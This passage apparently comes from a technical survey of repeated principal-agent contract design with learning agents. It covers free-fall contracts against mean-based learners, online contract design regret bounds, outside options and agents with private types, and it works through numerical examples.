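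Liu and Ratliff describe another 2024 paper, by Scheid and others, that does assume no regret, in a stronger form. The agent's regret must stay low over every stretch of rounds in which the principal keeps her bonuses constant. If this regret grows like the square root of the stretch's length, the principal's regret is of order $T^{3/4}$. These agents are closer to those of the earlier sections, but an ordinary no-regret guarantee covers only the whole run, so a principal who changes her bonuses as she learns could not rely on it.

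### Learning a contract when only the principal learns

In a separate literature, often called *online contract design*, the agent best responds in every round and only the principal learns. In most of this work, the agent's action is hidden, so the principal can't tell from one outcome whether the agent worked. If working succeeds 55 per cent of the time and shirking 45 per cent, she has to repeat the same contract for a few hundred rounds to be reasonably sure which the agent is doing.

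*Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) studies an agent that can only work or shirk. The principal knows how likely each outcome is under either action, but not how costly the agent finds effort. A contract may set a separate payment for each of many outcomes, but the agent's decision depends only on how much more it expects to earn by working than by shirking. The agent works if this gap covers the extra cost of working. So the principal only has to search for a single number, the right gap, and she can calculate the cheapest contract that produces any given gap.

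If the agent's cost stays the same, the principal's regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithms. If a new agent with a different cost may arrive in every round, in any sequence, her regret against the best single contract in hindsight is of order $T^{2/3}$. Poiani and colleagues prove that both rates are the best possible, and neither depends on the number of outcomes.

With more actions and no further assumptions, the principal may have almost no chance to learn in time. Earlier work that Poiani and colleagues cite gives regret of order $T^{1-1/(2m+1)}$ for $m$ outcomes, and an almost matching lower bound. With ten outcomes, she would need about $10^{21}$ rounds to bring this down to 0.1 per round, even with a constant of one. The lower bound uses problems with a huge number of actions, which ordinary economic assumptions rule out. In *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately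 Optimal?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) assume that costlier actions lead to better outcomes and that effort has diminishing returns. The principal can then find a nearly optimal contract, among those that never pay more than the highest reward, in a number of rounds that is polynomial in the size of the problem.

Learning can be hard even when the principal sees the agent's action. In Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), *Contextual Search in Principal-Agent Games*, the principal offers a linear contract and observes the agent's choice, but the available actions change each round and their costs depend on a hidden list of $d$ numbers. With two actions, this includes pricing a product for a buyer who either buys or doesn't, where regret over $T$ rounds grows only like $\log\log T$. With three actions, regret can grow at least like $T^{1/4}$, even when $d$ is 2. Over $10^{12}$ rounds, $\log\log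 T$ is about 3 and $T^{1/4}$ is 1,000.

The third action makes learning hard because it keeps the principal from observing the comparison she needs. Suppose she wants to know whether the agent would prefer an unfamiliar action to doing nothing. If a familiar action is better than both for nearly every possible cost, the agent takes that one, and the principal learns almost nothing about the other two. Bonuses on named actions avoid this problem. In the model of Scheid and colleagues, the principal can force a choice between any two actions by putting large bonuses on them, which is why her search needs only about $d\log(dT)$ rounds. A linear contract raises the pay for all actions together, so she can't isolate a pair. However, the lower bound assumes that an adversary picks the available actions, and ordinary changes in circumstances may be much less harmful.

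### Simulations in which both sides learn

*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) reports experiments in which a principal and two agents all learn from scratch. All three use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method that adjusts a player's behaviour in small steps towards actions that have earned more reward. At every step, the principal offers both agents the same linear contract, with a share between 0 and 1, and the agents see the share before they act or refuse. The agents differ in a hidden level of efficiency, and acting has a fixed cost.

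If the principal learned as fast as the agents, she would quickly discover that offering a share of zero is her best response to agents that accept any offer. The agents would then learn that working earns them nothing, and production would stop. To prevent this, Tłuczek and colleagues make the principal learn much more slowly than the agents.

In the Coin Game, one of the two environments, agents collect coins on a grid, and each earns more from coins of its own colour. The experiment compared a greedy principal, who cares only about her own income, with one who always offers 2/3 and one who also loses reward when wealth is unequal. The results are averages over five runs.

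| Coin Game | Total welfare | Wealth of the poorest party | Equality (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy principal | 3.4 | −0.2 | 0.200 |
| Fixed share of 2/3 | 45.5 | 11.2 | 0.947 |
| Principal with a penalty for inequality | 45.5 | 14.7 | 0.992 |

Production nearly collapsed under the greedy principal, even though she learned more slowly. The results do not list her income separately, but it was at most 3.8, because total welfare was 3.4 and neither of the two agents averaged less than −0.2. The principal who always offered 2/3 kept a third of what the agents produced, which gave her at least 15. The greedy principal therefore failed to maximise even her own income, since a fixed contract that required no learning earned at least about four times as much.

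The results were less clear in the second environment, where agents gather resources, trade and build houses. Welfare was again lowest under the greedy principal, at 134.5, compared with 180.7 under the fixed share. It rose to 306.4 with a light penalty for inequality, but this figure varied a lot between runs. With heavier penalties, welfare was between 152 and 174.

These experiments show that a principal who learns by trial and error can destroy the agents' incentive to work before she finds a good contract. They don't test the search methods of Scheid and colleagues or of Liu and Ratliff, which are designed to find the smallest bonus that still works. PPO also isn't guaranteed to be no-regret, and the principal faced two agents instead of one. Tłuczek and colleagues studied whether contracts can be fair, so they did not compare the principal's income with $R^*$ or $D^*$.

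## How the agent learns and what it knows

The free-fall contract works only if the agent keeps working after the principal stops paying. A mean-based agent does this, but the bandit agents of the previous section, which add today's bonus to their average past reward, do not. The principal's best plan therefore depends on whether the agent responds to past pay or to current terms. It also depends on whether the agent knows something about its own costs that the principal doesn't.

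### Past averages or today's offer

A mean-based agent chooses based on each action's cumulative payoff from past rounds. The current contract affects those totals only after the agent has acted, so the agent is about equally likely to take a given action whether the principal offers a share of 0 or 0.9 this round.

This inertia can also hurt the principal. Suppose she offers nothing in the running example for 300,000 rounds and then switches to a share of 0.9. At the switch, action 2's total is −50,000. It then grows by about 0.283 per round, so the agent keeps doing nothing for another 176,000 rounds. Action 3 takes the lead only after 857,000 rounds at the 0.9 share.

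An agent that can read the contract before it acts could instead treat each contract as a separate problem, with its own set of totals. Lin and Chen's agent similarly sees a signal before it acts, and they measure its regret against the best rule for assigning an action to each signal. An agent can keep this regret low by running an ordinary no-regret algorithm separately for each signal. With $n$ actions and $|S|$ signals, the regret is then of order $\sqrt{n|S|T}$.

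If the signal is the posted contract itself, it follows from the definitions that the free fall stops working. Under the plan that offers just above 2/3 for 600,000 rounds and nothing for the next 600,000, the agent sees two contracts, so its regret is at most about 2,700, assuming three actions and a constant of one in the regret bound. Under the zero contract, action 1 earns 0 and action 2 loses 1/6, so the agent can take action 2 in at most about 16,000 of the unpaid rounds. The principal earns 1/3 per round in the first half and almost nothing in the second. Her average is about 0.17 per round, half of what a static contract would earn.

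In the long run, no sequence of contracts earns the principal more than the best static contract, provided she uses a limited number of different contracts. In the rounds with any given contract, the agent nearly always best responds to it, so her average payoff in those rounds is at most $R^*$, apart from an error that shrinks over time. Her overall payoff is an average of these amounts, so the same limit applies. The agent doesn't need a no-swap-regret algorithm for this protection. EXP3 is enough if it keeps a separate set of totals for each contract, though it is vulnerable to a free fall if it keeps only one set.

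This protection makes the agent learn more slowly. If the principal changes the share slightly in every round, no contract comes up twice, and the regret bound gives no useful guarantee. The agent could avoid this by grouping similar contracts. With 100 groups, each covering a range of 0.01, its regret over a million rounds is of order 17,000, or 0.017 per round, ten times as much as with a single set of totals. The principal could still run a small free fall inside a group, but moving the share by 0.01 changes the agent's payoff from any action by at most 0.01 per round.

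Success rates do not depend on the contract, so an agent that knows its costs can avoid the grouping by learning how often each action succeeds. It can then calculate $\alpha R_i - c_i$ for any share, including one it has never been offered. After 10,000 tries of action 2, its estimate of that action's success rate would typically be off by about half a percentage point, which is accurate enough to pick the right action at a share of 0.7.

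An agent may also choose actions based on only its recent payoffs. If it counts only the last 10,000 rounds, it stops working about 5,000 rounds after the principal stops paying. If she then offers 2/3 again to repeat the scheme, the agent takes only action 2 for the next 10,000 rounds, while the unpaid rounds drop out of its memory. Over the whole cycle she earns about 4,170, compared with 5,000 from the static contract.

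Pooling all past rounds makes the most sense when the agent can't see the terms before it acts, as with a secret credit-scoring formula. It makes much less sense for a written contract, because a worker can read that this month's bonus is zero and doesn't have to learn it from several months of low pay. When the terms are hidden, the agent can't sort its experience by contract, and it needs a no-swap-regret algorithm to guarantee that the principal gets no more than $R^*$.

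### What each side earns under each rule

The table shows the average payoffs in the running example, in the limit of many rounds, for an agent that pools its experience and for one that keeps a separate record for each contract.

| | Mean-based agent with one set of totals | Agent that learns separately for each contract |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 2/3 in every round | Principal 1/3, agent 1/6 | Principal 1/3, agent 1/6 |
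| Share of 2/3 for half the rounds, then nothing | Principal 5/12, agent 0 | Principal 1/6, agent 1/12 |

The free fall lowers the mean-based agent's payoff by 1/6 per round but raises the principal's by only 1/12. The remaining 1/12 is lost welfare, because the agent spends half of the rounds on action 2, which is less productive than action 3.

A principal who has to fix her plan in advance should choose the free fall only if she is more than two-thirds sure that the agent is mean-based, because she gains 1/12 if she is right and loses 1/6 if she is wrong. The risk is much smaller if she can change the plan as she goes. Under action 2 the project succeeds half the time, so the chance of 20 failures in a row soon after the pay stops would be about one in a million. She could take such a run as a sign that the agent has stopped working, and offer 2/3 again. An agent with separate records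 would then go straight back to action 3.

With linear contracts, there is a simple way to find out what a mean-based agent earns from any plan. The agent takes the action with the highest total, so each round changes that highest total by the agent's own payoff. At the end, the agent has earned the highest total, which is what its best single action would have earned. Per round, this comes to

$$\max_i\,(\bar\alpha R_i - c_i)$$

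where $\bar\alpha$ is the average share over the whole run. This amount never falls as $\bar\alpha$ rises, so the agent can gain from a dynamic contract only if the average share is higher than the share in the best static contract. In the running example, the average share in the free fall is 1/3. That is why the agent loses everything compared with a static share of 2/3, and loses nothing compared with a static share of 1/3.

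### When the free fall raises welfare

In the running example, the principal is indifferent between the two static contracts, and a small change in costs can break the tie. If the large effort costs 0.51 instead of 0.50, its breakpoint rises to about 0.687, where the principal would earn only 0.313. The best static contract is then a share of 1/3, under which the agent chooses the small effort. The principal earns 1/3, the agent earns nothing, and welfare is 1/3.

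The best free fall starts at 0.687 and pays for about 49 per cent of the rounds. The principal earns about 0.409 per round. The agent again earns nothing, so welfare is also 0.409, 23 per cent more than under the static contract. Welfare rises because the agent makes the large effort in nearly half of the rounds, which it never would under the static contract.

This example comes from Guruganesh and colleagues, with a smaller change in the cost. Their text numbers the actions differently from their table. It also has the principal pay for two thirds of the rounds, but the payoffs they report, 5/12 for the principal and zero for the agent, result from stopping halfway. If she paid for two thirds of the rounds, she would earn 7/18 (about 0.389) and the agent 1/18. Both would do better than under a static share of 1/3, but she can earn more by stopping earlier, which eliminates the agent's gain.

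### A family of problems in which both sides gain

In some problems, the dynamic contract that is best for the principal also benefits the agent. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that such a contract can raise welfare by a factor of order $n$, the number of actions, and the agent's payoff by a factor of order $\log n$.

Their construction is close to the family with doubling rewards from the discussion of free-fall contracts. Let doing nothing cost nothing and bring nothing. Every other action $i$, from 2 up to $n$, brings an average reward of $2^i$ and costs the agent $2^i - i/2$. Then

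- the welfare of action $i$ is $i/2$;
- its breakpoint is at a share of $1 - 2^{-i}$;
- at that breakpoint, the principal earns 1 and the agent earns $i/2 - 1$.

The principal earns the same at every breakpoint, because all the extra welfare from a better action goes to the agent. If the reward of action 2 is slightly higher, the best static contract is the one for action 2, which leaves the agent with nothing and produces a welfare of about 1, however productive the other actions are.

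A free fall that starts at action $n$ does far better. The table ignores the tiny increase in the reward of action 2.

| Number of actions | Static contract: principal, agent | Last action in the best free fall | Free fall: principal | Free fall: agent | Free fall: welfare | Highest possible welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1, 0 | action 3 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 100 | 1, 0 | action 6 | 47.3 | 2 | 49.3 | 50 |
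| 1,000 | 1, 0 | action 9 | 495.5 | 3.5 | 499.0 | 500 |

The agent gains because the principal ends the relationship before the average share has dropped very far. She lets the average share keep falling only while the agent's next action would bring her more than her average so far. Her average is close to $n/2$ and action $i$ brings her $2^i$, so she stops near action $\log_2 n$, when the agent's total payoff is still positive. The agent's part of the total welfare is small, and shrinks from 11 per cent with ten actions to less than 1 per cent with a thousand.

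In the published construction, the principal receives a reward of 2 when the agent does nothing, so paying nothing would be her best static plan. Setting this reward to zero repairs the example. The agent's starting payoff is then zero rather than positive, so its gain is an additive amount of order $\log n$ rather than a multiplicative factor.

Guruganesh and colleagues also note that the result doesn't need these exact numbers, because such problems make up a set of positive measure among all repeated contract problems. But the agent's gain depends on which static contract it would otherwise have had. If there are ten actions and the tiny extra reward goes to action 10 instead of action 2, the best static contract induces action 10 and leaves the agent 4 per round, while the free fall still gives it about 0.5. Moving the reward hardly changes the principal's payoffs, but the free fall now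 reduces the agent's income by seven-eighths and welfare from 5 to 4.6.

### Why a weaker guarantee can help the agent

An agent with no swap regret would not get the 0.5. The principal can't earn more than $R^*$ from such an agent, so she has no reason to offer anything but the best static contract, which gives the agent nothing. Guruganesh and colleagues call it counter-intuitive that the better algorithm leads to a worse outcome for the agent, and explain this result with two notions of equilibrium from game theory.

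In a *correlated equilibrium*, a mediator recommends an action to each player, and no player can gain by replacing any recommended action with another. In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, no player can gain by committing to one fixed action before hearing the recommendation. This condition is weaker, so every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse one. Play approaches the set of correlated equilibria if all players have no swap regret, and the larger, coarse set if they only have no regret. In some games, the coarse set contains outcomes that are better for everyone.

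The free fall in the running example meets the agent's coarse condition but fails the stricter one, since an agent that hears "take action 2" knows that the pay has stopped, and would rather do nothing. (The terms fit only the agent's side of the relationship. The principal isn't minimising regret, and if the agent's actions stayed the same, she would prefer never to have paid at all.)

The gain comes from limited liability. To get action 10 from an agent that best responds, the principal has to leave it 4 per round, so she settles for action 2. A mean-based agent later returns most of that money as unpaid effort, which makes the productive actions worth paying for. The unpaid effort replaces the up-front fee that limited liability rules out.

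### The agent's choice of algorithm

If the agent is software, its owner can choose the learning rule. Once the principal has fixed her plan, the owner does better with a rule that makes the agent stop working when the pay stops. In the running example, such a rule earns the owner 1/12 from the free fall, while the mean-based rule earns 0. The mean-based rule can help the owner only by changing which plan the principal picks, which requires her to know about the rule and expect the owner to keep it.

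The mutual gain is hard to keep because the agent must commit to its learning rule as well as use it. In the problem with ten actions, the principal pays during about 88 per cent of the rounds, and the agent earns 4 in each of them. If the owner replaced the algorithm when the payments stopped, the agent would average 3.5 per round instead of 0.5. A principal who foresaw this would not make the generous offer, and both sides would be back at the static contract.

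Without such a commitment, the safest choice depends on what the agent can observe. An agent that sees the contract can learn separately for each set of terms. An agent that doesn't see it can use a no-swap-regret algorithm. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* shows that only these algorithms limit every opponent to the Stackelberg value in every ordinary game. Both choices limit what the principal can take beyond $R^*$, but the agent may still earn nothing under the best static contract.

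### When the agent has private information

All this assumes the principal knows the agent's costs. A no-swap-regret algorithm can fail to protect an agent that has a *type*, meaning private information about its payoffs. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* studies games in which the learner's type is drawn afresh each round, with probabilities both sides know. It shows that in some simple games an opponent can earn more than the Stackelberg value, by an amount proportional to $T$, even if the learner runs a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each type.

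The same thing can happen with contracts. Suppose the agent can either work, which always succeeds, or rest, which always fails. Success is worth 1 to the principal. Work costs the agent 0.2 on half the days and 0.6 on the others, and only the agent knows each day's cost.

With a static contract, the principal can offer 0.2 and get work only on cheap days, or offer 0.6 and get work every day. Either way she earns 0.4 per day on average, so $R^*$ is 0.4. Now suppose she offers slightly more than 0.6 for the first third of the days and nothing afterwards, and the agent is mean-based and keeps separate totals for cheap and expensive days.

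| | First third: share of 0.6 | Last two thirds: no pay | Average share over the days worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap days (cost 0.2) | works, earns 0.4 | works, loses 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expensive days (cost 0.6) | works, earns 0 | rests | 0.6 |
| Principal's average payoff | 0.4 | 0.5 | |

On expensive days, work has no lead over rest, so the agent stops working as soon as the pay stops. On cheap days, work has built up a lead that lasts until the end, so the agent keeps working. The principal averages about 0.467, a sixth more than $R^*$. The agent still has no swap regret on either kind of day. On cheap days it always works, and its average payoff is 0, the same as it would have earned by resting. On expensive days it works only when the pay covers its cost.

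The argument that the principal can earn at most $R^*$ groups the rounds by the agent's action and replaces the contracts in each group with their average. Here the average share over the days worked is 0.2 for one type and 0.6 for the other. No static contract can pay the two types differently, because the principal can't tell them apart. By changing the contract over time, she in effect pays each type only its cost.

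The agent could notice the loss by comparing its records for low-cost and high-cost days. If it had behaved on low-cost days as it did on high-cost ones, working only while the pay lasted, it would have averaged 0.133 on those days instead of 0. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* covers such revisions with a measure called *linear swap regret*, which considers any linear transformation of the learner's whole plan, meaning the list of what it does for each type. If an algorithm doesn't keep linear swap regret low, some opponent in some game can beat the Stackelberg value by an amount proportional to $T$.

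Low linear swap regret is necessary for protection but not sufficient. The paper proves that a stricter measure, *polytope swap regret*, is sufficient. It treats each complete plan as a single action, and lets the learner replace one plan with another wherever it used the first. In the example, the agent followed the plan "work on cheap days, rest on expensive ones" after the pay stopped. Replacing it with "always rest" would have saved 0.2 on each cheap day. (If the learner mixes several plans, the same mixture can often be broken down into plans in more than one way, and the measure uses the breakdown that gives the least regret.)

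This protection takes more rounds to achieve as the number of types grows, because an agent with $N$ actions and $C$ types has $V = N^C$ plans. The paper's algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{TV\log V}$. With two actions and two types there are 4 plans, and regret over a million rounds is about 0.002 per round if the constant is one. With three actions and ten types there are 59,049 plans, and with the same constant the agent would need about 6.5 billion rounds to bring its regret down to 0.01 per round. The paper conjectures that this exponential growth is unavoidable. Low polytope swap regret is sufficient for the protection, and the paper conjectures that it is also necessary.

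Guruganesh and colleagues list finding the best contract plan against a learning agent with a hidden type as an open problem. An example shows that free falls can work in this setting with only two actions, while the principal needs at least three when the agent has no hidden type.

### The contrast with auctions

Auctions show how much private information can cost a learner. In the model of Braverman and colleagues, a seller offers one item per round to a single buyer, whose value for it changes at random from round to round. Economists call the seller's best fixed price the Myerson reserve. If the value is 1/2 or 1 with equal probability, a fixed price of either 1/2 or 1 earns her an average of 1/2 per round. But if the buyer is mean-based, she can collect almost 3/4 per round, which is the item's average value to the buyer.

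The seller first gives the item away to high bidders, which teaches the buyer to bid more than the item is worth to it. Later she charges high prices for the same bids, timing the change differently for each bid, and the buyer is left with almost no net gain. One such auction works for every distribution of values, so the seller doesn't have to know the buyer's distribution.

A mean-based agent under a contract can do better than this. In the ten-action problem it keeps 0.5 per round, and in the running example the principal earns 5/12 when the highest possible welfare is 1/2. The results differ because the seller can recover earlier gifts in money by charging the buyer more than the item is worth. A principal under limited liability can only stop paying and recover her money as unpaid effort, and the agent drifts to less productive actions while she does so.

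The seller's scheme also depends on a buyer who is willing to overbid. Braverman and colleagues consider a buyer who never bids above its value but is otherwise mean-based, in auctions where overbidding can never help it. The seller's best plan is then to charge winning bidders their own bids and lower the minimum price over time. Depending on the distribution of values, this can earn many times as much as the best fixed price, but still only a small fraction of what the items are worth to the buyer.

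They also adapt EXP3 into a no-regret algorithm against which the seller can earn no more than by charging the fixed price. So a buyer with private information can be a no-regret learner without giving up its surplus.

### Evidence on how people and firms learn

The main field evidence for no-regret learning comes from auctions. Besides the study of Bing advertisers by Nekipelov and others, Guruganesh and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Gali Noti and Vasilis Syrgkanis on predicting bids in repeated auctions as a sign that people behave consistently with no-regret learning.

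That is enough to support the static contract. It supports the free-fall contract much less, because low regret doesn't show whether a bidder pools its experience across different terms.

Advertisers also know less about the rules they face than most agents under a contract do. Braverman and colleagues note that search engines don't generally publish their formulas for setting minimum prices, and that these prices seem to change over time even when an advertiser has no competitors. A bidder can therefore only go by past results, whereas the same firm might react at once to a change in a written contract. Some advertisers also leave the bidding to commercial software, so their data show how the software bids.

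Some behavioural research suggests that agents respond to current terms. Liu and Ratliff's agent explores and takes today's bonus into account. They justify this model with work in behavioural and cognitive science, where researchers have widely used similar models to describe how people make repeated choices under uncertainty. But this research is about how people explore, and it doesn't test whether they keep working after a bonus ends.

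Measuring effort just after an announced pay cut would directly test how an agent learns. In the running example, a mean-based agent that has been paid for 600,000 rounds keeps working for another 600,000 without pay, while an agent that learns separately for each contract stops within about 16,000. The difference is large enough that even rough data on output would distinguish the two.

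## Whether the agent can walk away

After the pay stops in the running example, the agent spends 1/6 per round on a small effort and gets nothing for it. A worker would normally quit at that point, and the classical participation constraint rules this out. A learning agent can meet the constraint on average and still lose money in half the rounds. How much the principal gains from a free fall therefore depends on whether the agent cares about the average or each round.

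### What low regret guarantees

Doing nothing is one of the fixed actions used to measure regret, and under limited liability it never earns less than zero. The agent's expected total payoff over $T$ rounds is therefore at least $-\text{Reg}(T)$, whatever the principal offers. If regret is at most 3,000 over a million rounds, the agent is at most 0.003 per round worse off than if it had never worked. Guruganesh and colleagues note that an agent can achieve low regret without knowing $T$. With such an algorithm, the guarantee also applies to the agent's running total after each round.

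A rational agent instead compares, at each date, what it still expects to earn with what it could get elsewhere. In Sannikov's model, for example, the future utility that the principal promises the agent never falls below the value of doing nothing. The table shows the agent's payoffs in the running example under several versions of the condition, each with an outside option of zero.

| | Share of 2/3 in every round | Share of 2/3 for half the rounds, then nothing |
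|---|---|---|
| Average over all rounds | 1/6 | 0 |
| Lowest total so far, at any date | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest total still to come, at any date | 0 | $-T/12$ |
| Lowest expected payoff in any round | 1/6 | −1/6 |

The static contract meets all four versions, while the free-fall contract meets only the two that low regret guarantees. Under the free-fall contract, the agent has earned $T/12$ by the time the pay stops, and then loses all of it.

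The no-regret guarantee covers only the actions included in the agent's algorithm. If leaving isn't one of those actions, low regret doesn't ensure that the agent earns as much as it could elsewhere. Adding "leave" as an action works only if the agent can come back. Multiplicative weights starts by giving every action the same probability, so an agent with three actions plus "leave" would leave in the first round with probability 1/4. If leaving were permanent, the relationship would probably end within a few rounds, before the agent had learned anything. In the calculations below, taking the outside option therefore means sitting out one round, unless stated otherwise.

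The per-round condition also must use *expected* payoffs. At a share of 1/3, action 2 breaks even on average, but the agent gains 1/6 when the project succeeds and loses 1/6 when it fails. An agent that quit after any losing round would soon leave even a good static contract. Even in expectation, a learner can't always meet the condition, because it has to try some actions to find out that they lose money.

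### An outside option worth $w$ per round

Suppose the agent earns $w$ in any round it sits out. The figures that follow are new calculations from the free-fall theorem, not published results.

An agent that works gives up $w$, which has the same effect on its choices as adding $w$ to the cost of actions 2 and 3 and leaving the outside option at zero. Both costs rise by the same amount, so the breakpoint between these two actions stays at 2/3. The breakpoint at which the agent starts working rises to

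$$\frac{1/6 + w}{1/2} = \frac13 + 2w$$

If $w$ is at most 1/6, a static share of 2/3 still gives the agent enough, and the principal earns 1/3 per round. With a static share of $1/3 + 2w$, she would earn only $1/3 - w$.

A free fall that starts at 2/3 now has to end when the average share reaches $1/3 + 2w$, because the agent sits out after that. The principal must therefore pay for a fraction $(1/3 + 2w)/(2/3) = 1/2 + 3w$ of the rounds. She earns 1/3 per round while she pays and 1/2 afterwards, so her average is

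$$\left(\tfrac12 + 3w\right)\tfrac13 + \left(\tfrac12 - 3w\right)\tfrac12 = \tfrac{5}{12} - \tfrac{w}{2}$$

Her gain over the static contract is $1/12 - w/2$.

| Outside option $w$ | Fraction of rounds with pay | Principal's average | Agent's average | Principal's gain over $R^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.417 | 0 | 0.083 |
| 1/24 | 5/8 | 0.396 | 1/24 | 0.063 |
| 1/12 | 3/4 | 0.375 | 1/12 | 0.042 |
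| 1/6 | 1 | 0.333 | 1/6 | 0 |

The agent always gets $w$ on average, as it would under a classical contract whose participation constraint binds. But each extra unit for the agent lowers the principal's payoff by only half a unit, because the longer paid phase keeps the agent on action 3 for more rounds and the extra welfare supplies the other half.

The gain disappears at $w = 1/6$, which is also what the agent earns under a static share of 2/3. So if the agent can easily move to another principal who offers that contract, the first principal gains nothing from a free fall. She and the agent together earn at most 1/2, so if the agent can get 1/6 elsewhere, she can keep at most 1/3. But if the other principal offers the equally profitable share of 1/3, the agent would earn nothing there, so the threat of leaving has no effect.

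Once $w$ exceeds 1/6, action 2 is never the agent's best choice, so the agent either sits out or makes the large effort. With only two relevant options, the principal can't do better than the static contract.

In problems where a free fall benefits both sides, a modest outside option may leave the principal's earnings unchanged. In the ten-action problem with doubling rewards, the best free fall earns the principal 4.1 per round and leaves the agent 0.5, so any $w$ up to 0.5 leaves this plan unchanged. But the agent loses heavily in some rounds. It earns 4 per round while the principal pays, and soon after she stops, it takes action 9, which costs it 507.5 per round. Its average stays positive because it takes that action only briefly.

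### Refusing work that today's pay does not cover

Now suppose the agent still chooses actions by cumulative totals but refuses any action whose cost exceeds today's expected payment. This rule requires the agent to see the contract and know how often each action succeeds, but not to work out which action is best today.

In the running example, the agent now stops working as soon as the pay stops, and the usual free fall earns the principal only 1/6 per round. She could instead lower the share only to 1/2, which covers the cost of action 3 and would leave her 1/2 if the agent took that action. But a mean-based agent takes action 3 only while the average share so far is at least 2/3, so for every round at 1/2, the principal needs earlier rounds above 2/3 to compensate. She can't raise the average above 2/3 while the agent is still taking action 2, because the agent switches to action 3 as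 soon as the average passes that level. The rounds with action 3 therefore earn her at most 1/3 per round on average.

Once the average share falls below 2/3, the agent takes action 2, which requires a share of at least 1/3. The principal then keeps at most 2/3 of a reward that arrives half the time, so it again earns at most 1/3 per round. No sequence of linear contracts beats $R^*$, and the same argument works whenever the agent has only two working actions.

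With a third working action, the principal can still gain over the static contract. A share of $c_i/R_i$ covers the cost of action $i$. For the cheapest working action, this share equals the breakpoint, so the principal can't pay less than under the static contract. For more expensive actions, the breakpoint is usually higher, because the static contract must also stop the agent from switching to something cheaper. With a learning agent, past earnings can prevent that switch instead.

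We add a fourth action to the running example, with an average reward of 2 and a cost of 4/3. A success must then be worth 2, so actions 2 and 3 succeed half as often as before. The new breakpoint is 5/6, where the principal again earns 1/3, so $R^*$ is unchanged. She can now offer the following plan, with a small amount added to break ties.

| | Share | The agent takes | Agent's payoff | Principal's payoff |
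|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 5/6 | action 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Second half | 1/2 | action 3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | 2/3 | | 1/6 | 5/12 |

During the second half, the average share falls from 5/6 to 2/3, and action 3 has the highest total throughout. The agent never works at a loss, so the plan meets the participation constraint in every round. But it violates incentive compatibility, because at a share of 1/2 the agent could earn 1/12 per round by taking action 2. The classical contract has to meet both constraints in every round, and the principal profits here by relaxing only incentive compatibility.

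If the agent would also work at a loss, the best free fall would earn the principal about 0.483. The agent's refusal to work at a loss thus removes less than half of her gain. If the agent demands at least 1/12 in every round, her gain shrinks further but doesn't disappear. She can offer 5/6 for a third of the rounds and 7/12 afterwards, which earns her about 0.389.

The effect is larger in the ten-action problem. The principal can set the share at action 10's breakpoint for the first 37.5 per cent of the rounds, then lower it in steps that just cover the costs of actions 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 in turn. She earns about 2.3 per round, compared with 1 under the static contract and 4.1 under the best free fall. The agent averages 1.5 per round, three times what it would earn under the free fall.

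In Liu and Ratliff's bandit games, the agent's outside option in every round is its best arm without a bonus. But the agent judges that option by the rewards it has received, so a few unusual rewards may lead it to accept a bonus that is too small or refuse a generous one.

### Leaving after a loss

An agent might leave once its total payoff from the relationship with the principal falls below zero, but this rule does not protect it from a free fall. In the running example, its total payoff reaches zero only at the end, when it is too late for leaving to help.

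A more cautious agent could leave permanently after giving back a fraction $\varphi$ of the most it had earned. It earns 1/6 in each paid round and loses 1/6 in each unpaid one, so it tolerates $\varphi$ unpaid rounds for every paid round. A principal who knows this pays for a fraction $1/(1+\varphi)$ of the rounds and earns

$$\frac13 + \frac{\varphi}{6(1+\varphi)}$$

per round. If the agent tolerates losing half of its earnings, she pays for two thirds of the rounds and averages about 0.389. If it tolerates losing only a tenth, she averages 0.348, barely more than $R^*$. But if she overestimates the agent's tolerance, she can do worse than with the static contract. A plan that pays for only half of the rounds is better than the static contract only if the agent gives back more than two thirds of its earnings before leaving.

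A forward-looking agent would leave as soon as it knew that the pay had stopped for good, because its past earnings don't affect what it can still earn. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) studies an agent of this kind. The agent pays a fixed cost to enter an arrangement in which evidence can accumulate indefinitely and either party can stop. It decides whether to continue by dynamic programming, comparing the value of stopping now with the expected value of going on. Unlike a no-regret agent, it doesn't learn from past payoffs.

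Agents can also learn when to refuse. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026) simulates a professor who writes recommendation letters. Every 50 interactions, the professor proposes a contract, which can carry a price, and a learning receiver accepts or refuses it. In 100 trials of 200,000 interactions each, the receiver accepted increasingly often until it accepted almost every contract. It also tended to accept expensive contracts more often than cheap ones. The paper hypothesizes that a higher price may shift more of the risk to the professor. These contracts concern information, not pay for hidden effort, so the results provide little evidence about a free fall, but they show that a learner's early refusals need not mean the offer is bad.

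The simulations by Tłuczek and colleagues are closer to the contract problem. Their agents could refuse a contract but had to learn when to do so. In the Coin Game, the poorest party under the greedy principal had a wealth of −0.2. That party must have been an agent, because a principal who pays out a share between 0 and 1 of what she receives can't lose money. Being able to refuse therefore didn't fully protect agents while they were still learning.

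A brief search found no papers from 2025 or 2026 that give a no-regret agent an outside option, or a right to leave, under a hidden-action contract.

### A principal with alternatives of her own

The principal may also have an outside option. If she can earn 0.4 per round elsewhere, she should reject the static contract in the running example, which earns her 1/3, and accept the free fall, which earns her 5/12. But she then earns less than 0.4 per round during the paid half and has to make up the difference in the unpaid half. If the agent leaves when the pay stops, she would have done better to take the outside option.

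Collina, Gupta and Roth (2024), in *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents*, study a principal who can choose among several agents or hire nobody. Their example is a college endowment that can give its money to one of $k$ fund managers or put it in an index fund at no cost. The endowment's return in each round is the difference between its investment's performance and the index, so the outside option earns zero. In each round,

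- the principal picks an agent and offers it a contract, or takes the outside option;
- the chosen agent picks an effort level between 0 and 1, at a cost that rises faster as effort increases;
- market conditions, which may follow any pattern at all, combine with the effort to determine the return.

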